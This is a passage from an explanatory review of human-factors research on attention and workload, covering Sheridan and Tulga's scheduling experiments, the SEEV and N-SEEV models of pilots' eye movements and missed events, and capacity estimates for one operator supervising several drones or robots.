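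People earned nearly as much as the algorithm. The algorithm did slightly better with little or no discounting and slightly worse with heavy discounting. This was also true of the runs at half speed, so the 65 percent that people earned there was close to what the algorithm earned. People lost most of the remaining value because there was too much work, not because they chose badly.

Similar scores don't prove that people plan the way the algorithm does, since different orders can earn almost the same. Sheridan and Tulga therefore also compared which blocks the person and the algorithm completed, and how often they were working on the same block. A moderate discount on later steps gave the best match in the blocks completed, and for several people the time spent on the same block peaked at about the same discount. With other discounts the algorithm completed more blocks than people did but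 earned hardly any more, so the extra blocks were mostly unimportant. The bonfire setting gave poorer and less consistent fits. The results are reasonable evidence that people looked a step or two ahead and cared more about value than about the nearest deadline. But the researchers chose the discounts after seeing the data, which came from three people.

Pattipati, Kleinman and Ephrath later built another model of how people choose among tasks with different values, durations and deadlines, again starting from what an ideal decision maker would do (*A dynamic decision model of human task selection performance*, 1983).

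### Planning and workload under overload

Sheridan and Tulga drew everyday advice from these results. People with a lot to do, short deadlines and new tasks constantly arriving should not plan far ahead. They should mostly do the most important task first, even if another is due sooner. Planning ahead is useful when there is time to see what is coming and few surprises are likely.

The evidence for the first half of this is weaker than it sounds. Slight discounting beat full planning by a small margin in the basic and fast-block runs they showed. They didn't report the same advantage for the half-speed runs, which had the heaviest load. The argument for short plans depends on surprises, but entirely predictable work can also badly overload a person.

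Tulga also asked people how heavy their workload felt. For each condition, he calculated a loading factor, which in simple cases equals the fraction of time the tasks require. *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* (Sheridan, 1983) summarizes this work, reporting that perceived workload rose with the loading factor as long as people could keep up, then fell as the load increased further. Sheridan thought it was as though people cared less as their performance got worse.

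Another possibility is that people who can't do everything drop some tasks and then really do have less to think about. Either way, a moderate rating can come from an operator who is comfortably busy or from one who has dropped half the work. Telling them apart requires counting the missed tasks.

Daryanian, another student in Sheridan's laboratory, then studied what people base these ratings on. He used the same blocks and combined three arrival rates, three block speeds and three removal speeds, for 27 conditions and 351 possible pairs. Three people worked for 100 seconds in each condition of a pair, then said which had the higher workload and how sure they were. Reported workload closely followed how often new blocks arrived, but not how fast they moved or how quickly the person could remove them.

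This is odd if workload means the fraction of time the tasks require. Halving the speed of work doubles that fraction, as doubling the number of blocks does, and in Tulga's runs it had the largest effect on the score. Sheridan's explanation was that people changed their strategy radically when blocks arrived more often, but not when the other two variables changed, at least over the ranges tested. People seem to notice the number of new decisions more than the time the work takes. An operator whose tasks take longer may therefore fall behind without reporting a heavier workload.

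### From blocks to vehicles

A person who supervises several uncrewed vehicles has much the same problem as a person with the blocks. From time to time a vehicle needs a new route, a decision about a target or help with a fault. Each request takes time to handle, some matter more than others, and for some a late answer is worthless. Later models of attention to robots also start from how often a robot needs help and how long the help takes.

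If each queue stands for a vehicle, the basic version has one person supervising three vehicles that each need 5 seconds of help every 20 seconds. A fourth vehicle would raise the load from 0.75 to 1.0 and bring a new request every 5 seconds on average, as in the run with more frequent blocks. Judging by that run, the operator would achieve slightly more with the fourth vehicle but miss more than three times as much.

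People could start work on a new block as soon as they turned to it, but an operator who turns to another vehicle first has to work out where it is and what it was doing. Tulga's algorithm can include a delay for switching between queues, so the model could cover this if somebody measured the delay. Leaving a block also did no harm until its deadline was close, whereas a vehicle that has strayed off course may need more help the longer it is left.

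The blocks were harder than vehicles in one respect, because they kept arriving at the same average rate however far behind the person was. A vehicle that has stopped to wait for help usually makes no further requests until it gets help, which limits the load but leaves the vehicle idle.

The largest difference is that every block was in plain view, with its value and deadline, from the moment it appeared. An operator often has to look at a vehicle to discover that it needs anything. The operator must then divide time between checking vehicles, which Sheridan's rule covers, and helping them, which Tulga's schedule covers. If each of four vehicles needs a one-second check every ten seconds, the checks take 40 percent of the operator's time. The remaining 60 percent is no longer enough even for three vehicles that each need 5 seconds of help every 20, because that help takes 75 percent.

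## The SEEV model and the noticing of unexpected events

In Sheridan's model, the supervisor looks at a display when the information is worth the time it takes. Real operators also look at things because they flash, and neglect things that are out of the way. In 2001 Christopher Wickens and colleagues at the University of Illinois combined these influences with the ones Senders and Carbonell had studied. They named their model SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value.

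*Salience* is how strongly an area, or an event in it, catches the eye, for example through contrast or a sudden change. *Effort* is what it takes to move attention there. It grows with distance, especially if the head has to turn as well as the eyes, and with whatever else the person is thinking about. *Expectancy* is how often the person expects something new in the area, and *value* is how much that news matters. The published equation is

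P(attend) = a × salience − b × effort + c × expectancy + d × value,

where a, b, c and d are weights. P(attend) stands for the probability that the person attends to the area next, but nothing in the equation keeps it between zero and one. In practice, modelers calculate a score for each area and divide it by the total for all areas.

Wickens and his colleagues also gave a shorter equation for an ideal observer, with only expectancy and value. A well-trained pilot should look at a display because it is likely to show useful new information, not because it is bright or close by. Designers can bring pilots closer to this ideal by making important events conspicuous and putting important displays where they are easy to look at.

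### Expectancy and value

Expectancy in SEEV comes from Senders's bandwidth, and value corresponds to cost in Carbonell's queueing model. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) treats a high-bandwidth area as one where people expect frequent change, and describes value as the value of an event or the cost of missing it. Senders used "bandwidth" to mean the highest frequency in a signal, but in SEEV it usually has the looser meaning of how often anything changes in an area, so it also applies to text messages and warning lights.

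Separating expectancy from value helps with an old ambiguity about why pilots look at some instruments more often than others. Fitts took frequent looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Eisma and colleagues cite Neville Moray's suggestion that pilots may have looked often at some of those instruments simply because the pointers moved fast. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a cockpit because the readings that change fastest are often the ones the pilot most needs.

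An experimenter with artificial dials can vary one factor at a time. Eisma and colleagues (2018) describe three experiments in which Fleetwood did this, each with four dials and five participants. He varied the bandwidth, the points for catching an excursion, whether a dial flashed, and how long a person had to wait to see a new dial. Each factor changed how long people looked at the dials. The samples were small, but the experiments covered all four terms of SEEV in a single kind of task.

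The published equation adds expectancy and value, but some versions multiply them. With addition, the model predicts that people will look at a constantly changing display even if it is useless. With multiplication, it predicts that they will look at neither that display nor an important one that they expect not to change. Multiplication is closer to how Carbonell combined cost and probability.

### A worked example

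Suppose a pilot is flying by hand in clear weather and has three areas to watch: the instrument panel, a map display and the view outside. The pilot's two tasks are flying the aircraft, which has a priority of 2, and navigating, which has a priority of 1. To find an area's value, the modeler multiplies its relevance to each task by that task's priority and adds the results. If the panel has a relevance of 2 to flying and 1 to navigating, its value is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. If the map has a relevance of 0 to flying and 2 to navigating, its value is 2. If the outside view has a relevance of 1 to both, its value is 3.

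These numbers are made up, but Wickens, McCarley and Thomas chose theirs in much the same way for the landing study described below, using the smallest whole numbers that kept everything in the right order.

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Product | Share from product | Sum | Share from sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | 3 | 5 | 15 | 65% | 8 | 50% |
| Map display | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9% | 3 | 19% |
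| Outside view | 2 | 3 | 6 | 26% | 5 | 31% |

When the aircraft enters cloud, the expectancy of the outside view drops from 2 to 0. If the model multiplies its terms, the panel's share rises to 88 percent and the map's to 12, and the pilot never looks out. If the model adds them, the pilot still spends 21 percent of the time looking out. Pilots in the landing study looked out more often than a multiplicative model predicted. Wickens and his colleagues thought that a careful pilot who needs to see the runway before landing would glance out now and then to check whether it had appeared.

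Effort depends on where the pilot is looking now. In the landing study, moving to a display alongside counted as an effort of 1, and moving up or down, or past another display, counted as 2. The researchers subtracted each area's effort from 3 and added the result to the area's product. If our pilot is looking at the panel in clear weather, with the map beside it and the window above, the map scores 2 + (3 − 1) = 4 and the outside view scores 6 + (3 − 2) = 7. The next look away from the panel goes to the map with a probability of 36 percent, compared with 25 percent if we ignore effort.

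Only a little of that increase comes from the map being closer. If the map and the window were both right next to the panel, the map's chance would be 33 percent, because adding a similar bonus to every area increases the low scores by the largest proportion. This effect comes from the arithmetic and isn't meant as a claim about people.

The shares in the table also assume that the eyes can stay on the same area from one look to the next. In one version of the model, they had to move to a different area after every look, so no area could get more than half of all looks. In the clear-weather example, again ignoring effort, the panel would then get 45 percent of the looks, the map 16 percent and the outside view 39 percent. The prediction depends a good deal on what counts as a separate look, as it did with Senders's correction for repeats.

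### Tests with pilots and drivers

The best results come from light aircraft. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues had 12 instrument-rated pilots fly a realistic simulator while watching for other aircraft outside and reading back messages. The pilots received traffic information and flight instructions by voice, on displays, or both. They did slightly worse with the displays than with voice because they had to look down to read them, and getting the information both ways didn't help.

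The researchers then compared where the pilots looked with a model based on expectancy and value that they had derived from an earlier experiment. This was closer to a prediction than the test of Carbonell's model was. Across three such studies, SEEV accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in the time pilots spent looking at each area.

The fit was somewhat worse in a highly automated airliner. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed attention in a Boeing 747 simulator, which means the model explained about 72 percent of the variance. A pilot who only monitors the automation has more freedom in where to look than one who must keep the aircraft level, so we might expect a model based on the task to predict attention less well.

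NASA set a harder test by giving five modeling teams the same recordings of simulated landings. Three pilots flew approaches in cloud, some with a synthetic vision display, which draws a picture of the terrain ahead. *An Overview of the NASA Aviation Safety Program (AvSP) Systemwide Accident Prevention* (Foyle, Goodman and Hooey, 2003) summarizes the results, including those of Wickens, McCarley and Thomas, who used SEEV. They divided the cockpit into three or four areas, depending on the scenario, and each approach into four phases.

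Foyle and colleagues estimated that the model explained roughly 30 to 80 percent of the variance. For the model's first version, the correlation between predicted and observed looking time averaged 0.60 for individual pilots. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers averaged the three pilots' looking times, which removed individual habits. The model was worse at predicting moves from one area to another, with an average correlation of 0.42.

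Including effort didn't improve the predictions, and sometimes made them worse. The pilots seemed willing to look at a distant display if it had something useful on it. In the dial experiments at Delft, by contrast, the arrangement of the dials clearly affected where students looked. Perhaps experienced pilots are less put off by distance, or perhaps distance matters on a bank of dials mainly because people can see neighboring dials from the corner of the eye.

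A correlation across so few areas is weak evidence. With four areas, it must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level. For individual pilots and phases in the final version, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.99. Most were clearly positive, which is better evidence for the model than any single correlation.

Correlations can also hide large errors. If a model predicts shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent and a pilot's real shares are 80, 15 and 5, the correlation is 0.98, even though the prediction for the main display is off by 30 percentage points. A designer who wants to know how often a pilot will check a display also needs to know the size of the errors.

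The driving results show how much the model's fit depends on how the modeler defines the areas. Horrey and colleagues applied SEEV to people who used in-vehicle devices while driving in a simulator, and the model fitted well. But it had only two areas, the road and the device's display, so the share of attention on one determines the share on the other. Cassavaugh and colleagues later used a similarly simple model for experienced drivers and accounted for 88 percent of the variance. When they treated separate items in the road scene as areas, the model did no better than with randomly chosen weights. They had left out hazardous situations, and experienced drivers may look around little when nothing is wrong, which would leave less for a model to predict.

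### Pilots who noticed and pilots who didn't

NASA designed two of its landing scenarios so that, when the aircraft came out of the cloud, the runway wasn't where the instruments (in one scenario) or the synthetic picture (in the other) had shown it. One pilot noticed quickly both times and broke off the landing. The other two noticed late or not at all, and a first officer working with the experimenters had to remind them.

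If SEEV describes how a good pilot should look around, the alert pilot's looks should fit it best. They did in the scenario with the misleading instruments. Just before the runway came into view, his correlation with the model was 0.70, compared with −0.09 for one of the others, who never looked at the main flight display in that phase. The third pilot's eye-movement data were missing. In the scenario with the misleading synthetic picture, the alert pilot had the lowest correlation, 0.35, while the two who missed the problem had 0.86 and 0.91.

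Foyle and colleagues write that departures from the model's predictions clearly separated the good pilot from the poor ones. That claim seems too strong, because the difference reversed between the two scenarios. Both times, the alert pilot looked directly from one view to the other to compare them, then looked outside for more than five seconds. He began to climb away within a second of finishing. Neither of the others looked outside for that long. A model of average shares of attention can't represent such a comparison, which takes up only a few seconds of a flight.

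### How N-SEEV simulates noticing

Designers often want to know whether a pilot will notice a new warning light or an aircraft that has strayed onto the runway. Wickens's group extended the SEEV model to estimate this and called the new version N-SEEV, with the N for noticing. *N-SEEV* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) describes the model, which includes a random element and predicts how people divide their attention, the probability of each move between displays, and how many eye movements it takes to reach a new signal.

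The simulation begins with ordinary SEEV, which moves a simulated gaze around the cockpit at two looks a second. At some point an event appears, with its own salience, expectancy and value, and competes with the regular displays for the next look. The closer it is to the current point of gaze and the more it stands out, the sooner the gaze is likely to land on it. If that takes more than 7.5 seconds, the model counts the event as missed. The simulation is run many times with the gaze in different places, and the proportion of misses is the predicted miss rate.

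The researchers set salience using Itti and Koch's computer model, which calculates how much each part of an image stands out from its surroundings. They also added the effect of sudden changes. But a bright light may not attract a look. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011) point out in *Modeling the Control of Attention in Visual Workspaces* that guidance for designing warnings concentrates on salience, although the person's tasks and the surrounding displays also affect whether an alert gets noticed. For example, a flashing red warning is salient and valuable but may be unexpected, while an aircraft on the runway may be neither salient nor expected.

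The predicted chance of missing an event depends on the time limit. As a simplification, suppose every look has the same chance p of landing on the event. There are 15 looks in 7.5 seconds, so the chance that all of them miss the event is (1 − p)^15.

| Chance per look | Missed with a 5-second limit | Missed with a 7.5-second limit | Missed with a 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 74% | 67% |
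| 5% | 60% | 46% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 21% | 12% |

In N-SEEV, the chance of noticing the event changes with every look, because the gaze moves nearer to it or further away. The time limit matters as much there. Wickens and colleagues had no independent reason to choose 7.5 seconds. They chose that limit, and the rate of two looks a second, because they best fitted the data from an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter. People in that experiment had to notice changes in small labels showing what an autopilot was doing, under conditions that differed in clutter, layout and how much the changes stood out. The model's output correlated above 0.95 with both the noticing times and the miss rates. Because the settings were chosen to fit these data, the correlations show that the model can reproduce them, but not that it could have predicted them.

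### Predicted and observed misses

For a stronger test, the researchers collected 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light. Pilots missed 32 percent of all the events combined. The researchers used the term "black swan", borrowed from the writer Nassim Taleb, for a complete surprise, meaning the first or only such event in an experiment. They used "gray swan" for an event that came after an earlier one had put the pilot on guard.

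They then used N-SEEV to predict miss rates for three comparisons. The first compared complete surprises with less surprising events, all outside the cockpit. The second compared less surprising events inside and outside the cockpit. The third looked at complete surprises outside the cockpit and compared pilots with and without a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. The researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each condition.

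The table gives the observed miss rates. The last column follows from the slopes that Wickens and colleagues report for each comparison.

| Comparison | Observed miss rates | Observed difference (points) | Predicted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete surprise or less surprising, outside | 50% and 23% | 27 | 10 |
| Inside or outside the cockpit, less surprising | 41% and 23% | 18 | 11 |
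| With or without the highway display, complete surprise outside | 55% and 33% | 22 | 23 |

The model predicted the right direction every time and the effect of the highway display almost exactly. To represent that display, the researchers raised the expectancy and value of the panel's attitude display, which contained the highway, and lowered the value of the outside view. The simulated pilot then looked down more and missed more events outside, as real pilots did. This result is useful because a display that makes a route easier to follow can also make a pilot less likely to see an obstacle.

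The model predicted less than half of the effect of surprise. The researchers suggested that many of the experiments with complete surprises had used a highway display, which would have increased the observed misses. They also thought that a first failure might differ in kind from later ones, because pilots may not consider a failure possible until one happens. The model treats the change from impossible to unlikely as another small step on a scale.

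Over all six rates, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.73. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. Guessing the average observed rate, 37.5 percent, each time would have been within 18 points on all six and within 7 on two. The model therefore does somewhat better than this guess, even though the guess is based on the observed rates.

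With only six points, a correlation of 0.73 would also arise by chance about one time in ten. The points are not fully independent either, since the 23 percent for less surprising events outside appears in two of the comparisons. The researchers had set most of the model's constants beforehand, which counts in its favor, but they acknowledge that the limit of 7.5 seconds also gave the best correlation with these new data. The result is probably best described as a partial prediction.

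Wickens and colleagues then used N-SEEV to predict what pilots would miss under procedures that airlines had yet to adopt. If pilots had to watch a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft, the model predicted that they would miss 52 percent of completely unexpected events outside. If they also had to deal with an engine failure, which the researchers represented by narrowing the simulated field of view, the predicted miss rate rose to 83 percent. Both predictions assume a single pilot, and a second pilot should catch some of what the first misses.

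Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built SEEV into MIDAS, NASA's computer simulation of people operating complex systems, so that designers could try out displays without recruiting pilots for every version. Other researchers have applied SEEV in health care and to people working with robotic automation. Wickens and four colleagues have also worked on teaching people to divide their attention, and their paper on training drone sensor operators appears in the proceedings of a symposium on aviation psychology (ISAP, 2021).

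### Coarse ranks and flexible weights

Whole-number ranks are a crude measure. A rank of 3 only means "more than 2", but the calculation treats it as three times as much as 1. In Senders's six-dial experiment, the fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest, but ranking the dials from 1 to 6 would give it only six times the bandwidth.

The ranks come closer than the true bandwidths to the students' corrected figures. They give the fastest dial 29 percent of the looks and the slowest 5 percent, compared with 31 and 8 percent in the corrected figures and 40 and 3 percent from the true bandwidths. Ranks even out the differences between dials, much as the students did. But the close match is partly luck, because the ranks would be the same if the fastest dial were ten times faster.

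The modeler also has many numbers to choose. The worked example uses 11 (three expectancies, six relevances and two priorities) to predict two shares, since the third share follows from the other two. Someone who adjusted all 11 after seeing the eye movements could fit almost any set of shares.

Wickens and his colleagues limit this freedom by using the smallest whole numbers that work and by ranking tasks in an order that pilots already accept, with flying ahead of navigating. They limit it further when they take a model from one experiment to the next, as they did with the 12 pilots. But they also chose some of N-SEEV's settings because these reproduced how pilots had looked around in earlier simulations. The driving study's comparison with random weights is a good check on this problem, but unfortunately the pilot studies didn't include one.

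Eisma and colleagues objected in 2023 that Senders's and Wickens's models both consider only central vision. N-SEEV partly addresses this, because an event's salience and distance from the gaze affect whether it attracts a look. But it does this only for the one event the modeler adds, not for the ordinary movements of the other pointers, which can also draw the eye.

A rough model may be enough for a designer. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend such models for narrowing down possible layouts. If SEEV predicts that pilots will hardly ever look at a warning in one position, the designer can drop that layout and use expensive simulator time to test the others. Estimating how many warnings pilots will miss requires a much more accurate model.

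### Looking without seeing

N-SEEV counts an event as noticed if the gaze lands on it in time. People can look straight at something and still not notice it, especially when they don't expect it. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, and a model that predicts only where the eyes go cannot represent it.

Head-up displays are probably an example. They project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can read it while facing the outside world. In the 25 studies, pilots missed 36 percent of outside events with such a display and 27 percent without one, although the display should help them notice these events. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price also found that pilots were more likely to miss an aircraft on the runway when they flew with a head-up display, but they didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

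The symbols may sometimes have covered what the pilot needed to see, or they may have held the pilot's attention while the eyes pointed at the runway, as the single-channel assumption would suggest. The pooled results can't separate these explanations. The effect was also inconsistent, with the difference slightly reversed for complete surprises. Wickens and colleagues left head-up displays out of their test of N-SEEV and chose comparisons whose conditions the model could represent well, so the test didn't cover the case where pilots seem most likely to look at something without noticing it.

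The time limit can also hide the problem. Suppose that 25 of 100 pilots don't look at a warning in time, and that 15 of the 75 who do look fail to take it in, for a total of 40 misses. A modeler can match this total by shortening the time limit until 40 simulated pilots fail to look in time, but the explanation for 15 of the misses is then wrong. If a designer moves the warning to where every pilot will look at it, the model predicts no misses, but one in five of the real pilots would still miss it.

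## From instruments to vehicles: attention models in capacity estimates

Senders's students could read a dial in about half a second, and looking at the needle did not affect how it moved. When the channel is a vehicle, the operator has to take in the situation, decide what the vehicle should do next and give the command, which can take from a few seconds to more than a minute. The command also changes what the vehicle does afterwards, so the vehicle's state depends on when the operator last helped it.

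Engineers calculate how many such episodes fit into one person's time. The result is a *capacity estimate*, the maximum number of vehicles one operator can supervise to a stated standard.

### Turning a load into a number of vehicles

Senders's load sum carries over to vehicles. If every vehicle needs 2W looks a second and each look lasts D seconds, N identical vehicles take up a fraction N × 2WD of the operator's time. The operator has no time left when this fraction reaches one, so the limit is

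N = 1/(2WD).

A vehicle has no single needle with a bandwidth, so 2W here stands for how often the vehicle needs attention. If W is 0.05 Hz, each vehicle needs attention every ten seconds. If a look takes 0.4 seconds, as with a dial, one person can supervise 25 vehicles. If it takes 4 seconds, the limit is 2.5, or two whole vehicles.

The result is an upper bound because an operator can reach it only by working without a pause, with each request arriving just as the previous one ends. Real requests bunch together, and Senders and colleagues expected this to happen more often as requests become more frequent or take longer. The formula also assumes that the operator always knows which vehicle needs help and chooses it instantly.

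Designers therefore often aim for less than a full load. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (uncrewed aerial vehicles), cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. A 70 percent cap would lower the example's limits from 25 vehicles to 17, and from two to one. If one person supervises more than this, some vehicles will get help later than they need it.

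The formula treats requests as if they came at a fixed rate, but a drone with a new route may fly for a minute without help, however long it had to wait for the route. Suppose it runs acceptably for NT seconds after each look (its *neglect time*) and then needs IT seconds of help (its *interaction time*). It then needs a new look every NT + IT seconds. Using this interval instead of 1/(2W), and IT instead of D, gives

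N = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1,

which is the fan-out equation that Olsen and Goodrich proposed for robots. In the example, a vehicle that needs 4 seconds of help every ten seconds has a neglect time of 6 seconds, and the limit is again 2.5.

### What the vehicle models took from earlier work

The two formulas agree, but the researchers who use the fan-out equation don't derive it from Senders. Cummings and Mitchell credit it to work on ground robots and cite neither Senders nor Carbonell. The ratio is simple enough that robot researchers could have arrived at it on their own.

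Capacity estimates for drone supervision share the single-channel assumption of the instrument models. Cummings and Mitchell describe people as "serial processors" who can solve only one complex problem at a time. They cite a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by Paul Fitts, who was filming pilots' eyes at the time. The assumption is easier to defend for drones than for dials, because it applies to hard problems and not to every glance. An operator who is rerouting one drone may well hear another's alarm, but probably can't plan both routes at once.

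Sheridan is the most direct link between the two fields. He co-wrote *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), and Cummings and Mitchell thanked him in their 2008 paper. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Jacob Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), described below, doesn't use Tulga's algorithm, but it cites Sheridan and Tulga's experiments with blocks and deadlines as evidence that people are often poor schedulers. That seems a harsh reading, since the three people in Sheridan and Tulga's results earned nearly as much as the algorithm.

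*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* treats the operator as a server and the robots that request help as jobs in a queue. This is analogous to Carbonell's model, in which the instruments queue for the pilot's attention. But Carbonell's pilot had to look at an instrument to find out whether anything was wrong. The operator doesn't have to make that check, because a robot joins the queue only when it detects that it needs help.

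### Delay from lost situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Cummings and Mitchell defined the delay that occurs when an operator lacks this awareness and doesn't realize a vehicle needs help. They distinguished this delay from the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one, and from the time the operator spends solving the vehicle's problem.

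They added the first two delays together as a wait time, WT, and put it into the fan-out equation:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If a vehicle runs for 60 seconds without help and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the original equation gives a limit of five vehicles. If the vehicle also waits 15 seconds each time for the operator's attention, the new equation gives three.

To measure the delays, they had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. Nine of the twelve were serving officers or in officer training, and none had operated real aircraft of this kind. The aircraft followed planned routes on their own, but the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

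Groups of three people each used a different display. One group had a table of times, and another saw the same information on a colored timeline. A third group's timeline also included warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, whereas the other groups gave these commands by hand.

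Delay from lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for solving problems and 35 seconds for waiting in the queue. It accounted for 63 percent of all delay in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell included the wait times, their capacity estimates for the harder sessions fell by 36 percent with the most automated display and by up to 67 percent with the others.

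The display with recommendations backfired because people became so absorbed in removing the busy periods it predicted that they neglected the aircraft, and long queues formed late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these people were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

The measure of lost awareness is indirect. The researchers counted a delay as lost awareness if an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing else. Someone who had seen the problem and was thinking before clicking would be counted too. The measure also leaves out cases where a person is busy with one aircraft and unaware that a second needs help. A record of eye movements could have helped to separate these cases, but the researchers worked from mouse clicks and the simulation's own timings.

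The new equation also counts some of the operator's time twice. It adds the time a vehicle waits in a queue, but the operator spends that time working on other vehicles, and their interaction times already include that work. In the example, five vehicles that each wait 15 seconds come round every 90 seconds and need 75 seconds of attention between them, so the operator can still keep up. Whether five is too many depends on how much harm a 15-second wait does, which the equation leaves out.

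Cummings and Mitchell meant their equation to set an upper limit, not to predict an exact number. But a calculation that counts time twice may give a limit that people can exceed. The experiment couldn't show whether the lower estimates were more accurate, because everyone in it supervised four aircraft.

### Modeling how long the operator stays and where he goes next

Crandall and Cummings replaced the ratio with a simulation. Their model has four parts:

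- what happens to a robot while the operator is helping it, including how long the operator stays
- what happens to a robot while the operator is busy elsewhere
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the operator chooses.

They studied these in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. One person directs two, four, six or eight robots around an unfamiliar building and has eight minutes to bring out as many of 22 objects as possible. The robots find their own way, but the person has to give each one a destination and correct its route if it goes astray. Before a robot can pick up an object, the person has to find a particular US city on a map, a task that stands in for interpreting camera images. Any robot still inside when time runs out is lost, and the score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

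*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) describes how to fit the model. During each mission, the computer records at short intervals which robot the person is helping and what state every robot is in. Suppose the record shows three seconds of help for robot 1, a two-second gap, and then help for robot 3. This gives one example of an interaction, one of how robot 1 behaved afterwards, one of the person's choice of robot, and a switching time of two seconds.

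The simulation is built from these recorded pieces. When the simulated operator helps a robot, the program picks a real interaction that began with a robot in the same state, preferring those from about the same time in the mission. If the times differ by Δ seconds, the recorded interaction gets a weight of

exp(−Δ²/(2 × 10²)),

and its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total. With three suitable recordings from 0, 10 and 20 seconds away, the chances are 57, 35 and 8 percent. The program then picks a recording of what such a robot does when left alone, a switching time and a choice of the next robot, and so on until the eight minutes are over.

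The choice of robot is the hardest part to fit because it depends on the state of the whole team. The researchers distinguished 22 states a robot could be in, such as waiting for a destination or carrying an object along a known path. Eight robots can be in more than four million combinations of these states, even ignoring which robot is in which state. No experiment could cover them all, so the program also uses choices that people made in similar situations.

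Unlike Carbonell's model, this one needs no costs because it copies people's choices, but for the same reason it can't explain those choices. It also lets the choice depend on the true state of every robot, as if the operator always knew it. The interface showed warnings beside robots that needed help, but people can overlook a warning. Forgetting and failing to notice affect the model only indirectly, when they lengthen the recorded switching times or lead to odd choices.

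The switching times have the same flaw as the Air Force's counts of pilots' looks. They include both the time a person needs to choose a robot and the time spent watching because nothing needs doing.

The 2009 study divided sixty-four people into four groups of sixteen, each with a different amount of automation. The researchers fitted a separate model for each team size to data from the group with the least automation, then averaged the results of 5,000 simulated missions. The simulated number of objects collected almost matched the real number. The models slightly overestimated losses with six and eight robots, probably because getting every robot out in time takes precise decisions, which the models reproduced only roughly.

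This shows that the model can reproduce the data it was built from. A better test was to predict the effect of new software that suggested likely cities on the map. In a separate trial, the software shortened the search by about five seconds. The researchers shortened the recorded searches to match, ran the simulation again, and scaled the results to remove the original model's errors. All the predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals for the group that used the software. The model did well here because the software changed only one part of the task, and the size of that change was already known.

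### Predictions for other team sizes

A capacity estimate is most useful if a designer can watch people supervise a few vehicles and predict what would happen with more. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested this kind of prediction with twelve people on an earlier version of the same task. They used measurements from each team size to predict results at the others.

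People did best with four to six robots. With larger teams, they collected hardly any more objects and lost more robots. The fan-out equation gave an estimate in this range only with measurements from teams of six or eight, and its estimate rose almost in proportion to the size of the team measured. Someone who had tested only two robots would have greatly underestimated how many robots a person could manage.

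The error came from the neglect time. People with only a few robots had time to interfere, so they often changed a robot's route before it reached its goal. People with larger teams left the robots alone for longer and sent them deeper into the building. Interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between teams of two and eight robots.

A dial's bandwidth doesn't depend on the other dials, but how often a robot gets attention depends partly on how many others the operator has. In the formula N = 1/(2WD), W therefore depends on N, so a designer can't measure W with two robots and assume it will be the same with ten. Some of the attention a small team of robots gets is optional, like the extra looks Senders's students gave to slow dials.

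Adding wait times, as Cummings and Mitchell had proposed, made the estimates more consistent across team sizes. But the new estimates were lower than the four to six robots that people managed best with, even though the formula is meant to give an upper limit. Counting some of the operator's time twice would explain the low estimates.

A fourth method combined these times with how well each robot performed while the operator was helping or ignoring it. It also underestimated the limit, giving five from the measurements with six robots and three from all the others.

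The simulation did better at predicting the overall pattern. From measurements at any one team size, it predicted that larger teams would collect more objects, with diminishing gains, and lose more robots. Its predictions were somewhat pessimistic, and they were least accurate for large teams when based on measurements with two robots. Crandall and Cummings thought this was because people's choices and the robots' behavior when left alone both change with team size, while the simulation holds them constant. They suggested measuring at several team sizes and extrapolating from the trend, which should help but requires larger experiments.

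They also estimated how often people chose the robot that would have helped the score most. People did this less often as the team grew, so they might handle large teams better if something helped them choose.

### Telling the operator which robot to help

The 2011 paper pursued this idea, starting with sixteen people from the 2009 study. Their scores were again best with four to six robots. With eight, they could have left two robots outside and done as well as with six, but only three people did anything like this. The others sent in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

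Crandall and colleagues used the model to look for a better way of choosing robots. They divided the mission into eight one-minute periods and sorted the robots into five states. Robots making good progress always ranked last, which left 24 ways to rank the other four states in each period, or about 110 billion possible schedules for the mission. They searched for the schedule with the highest simulated score using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

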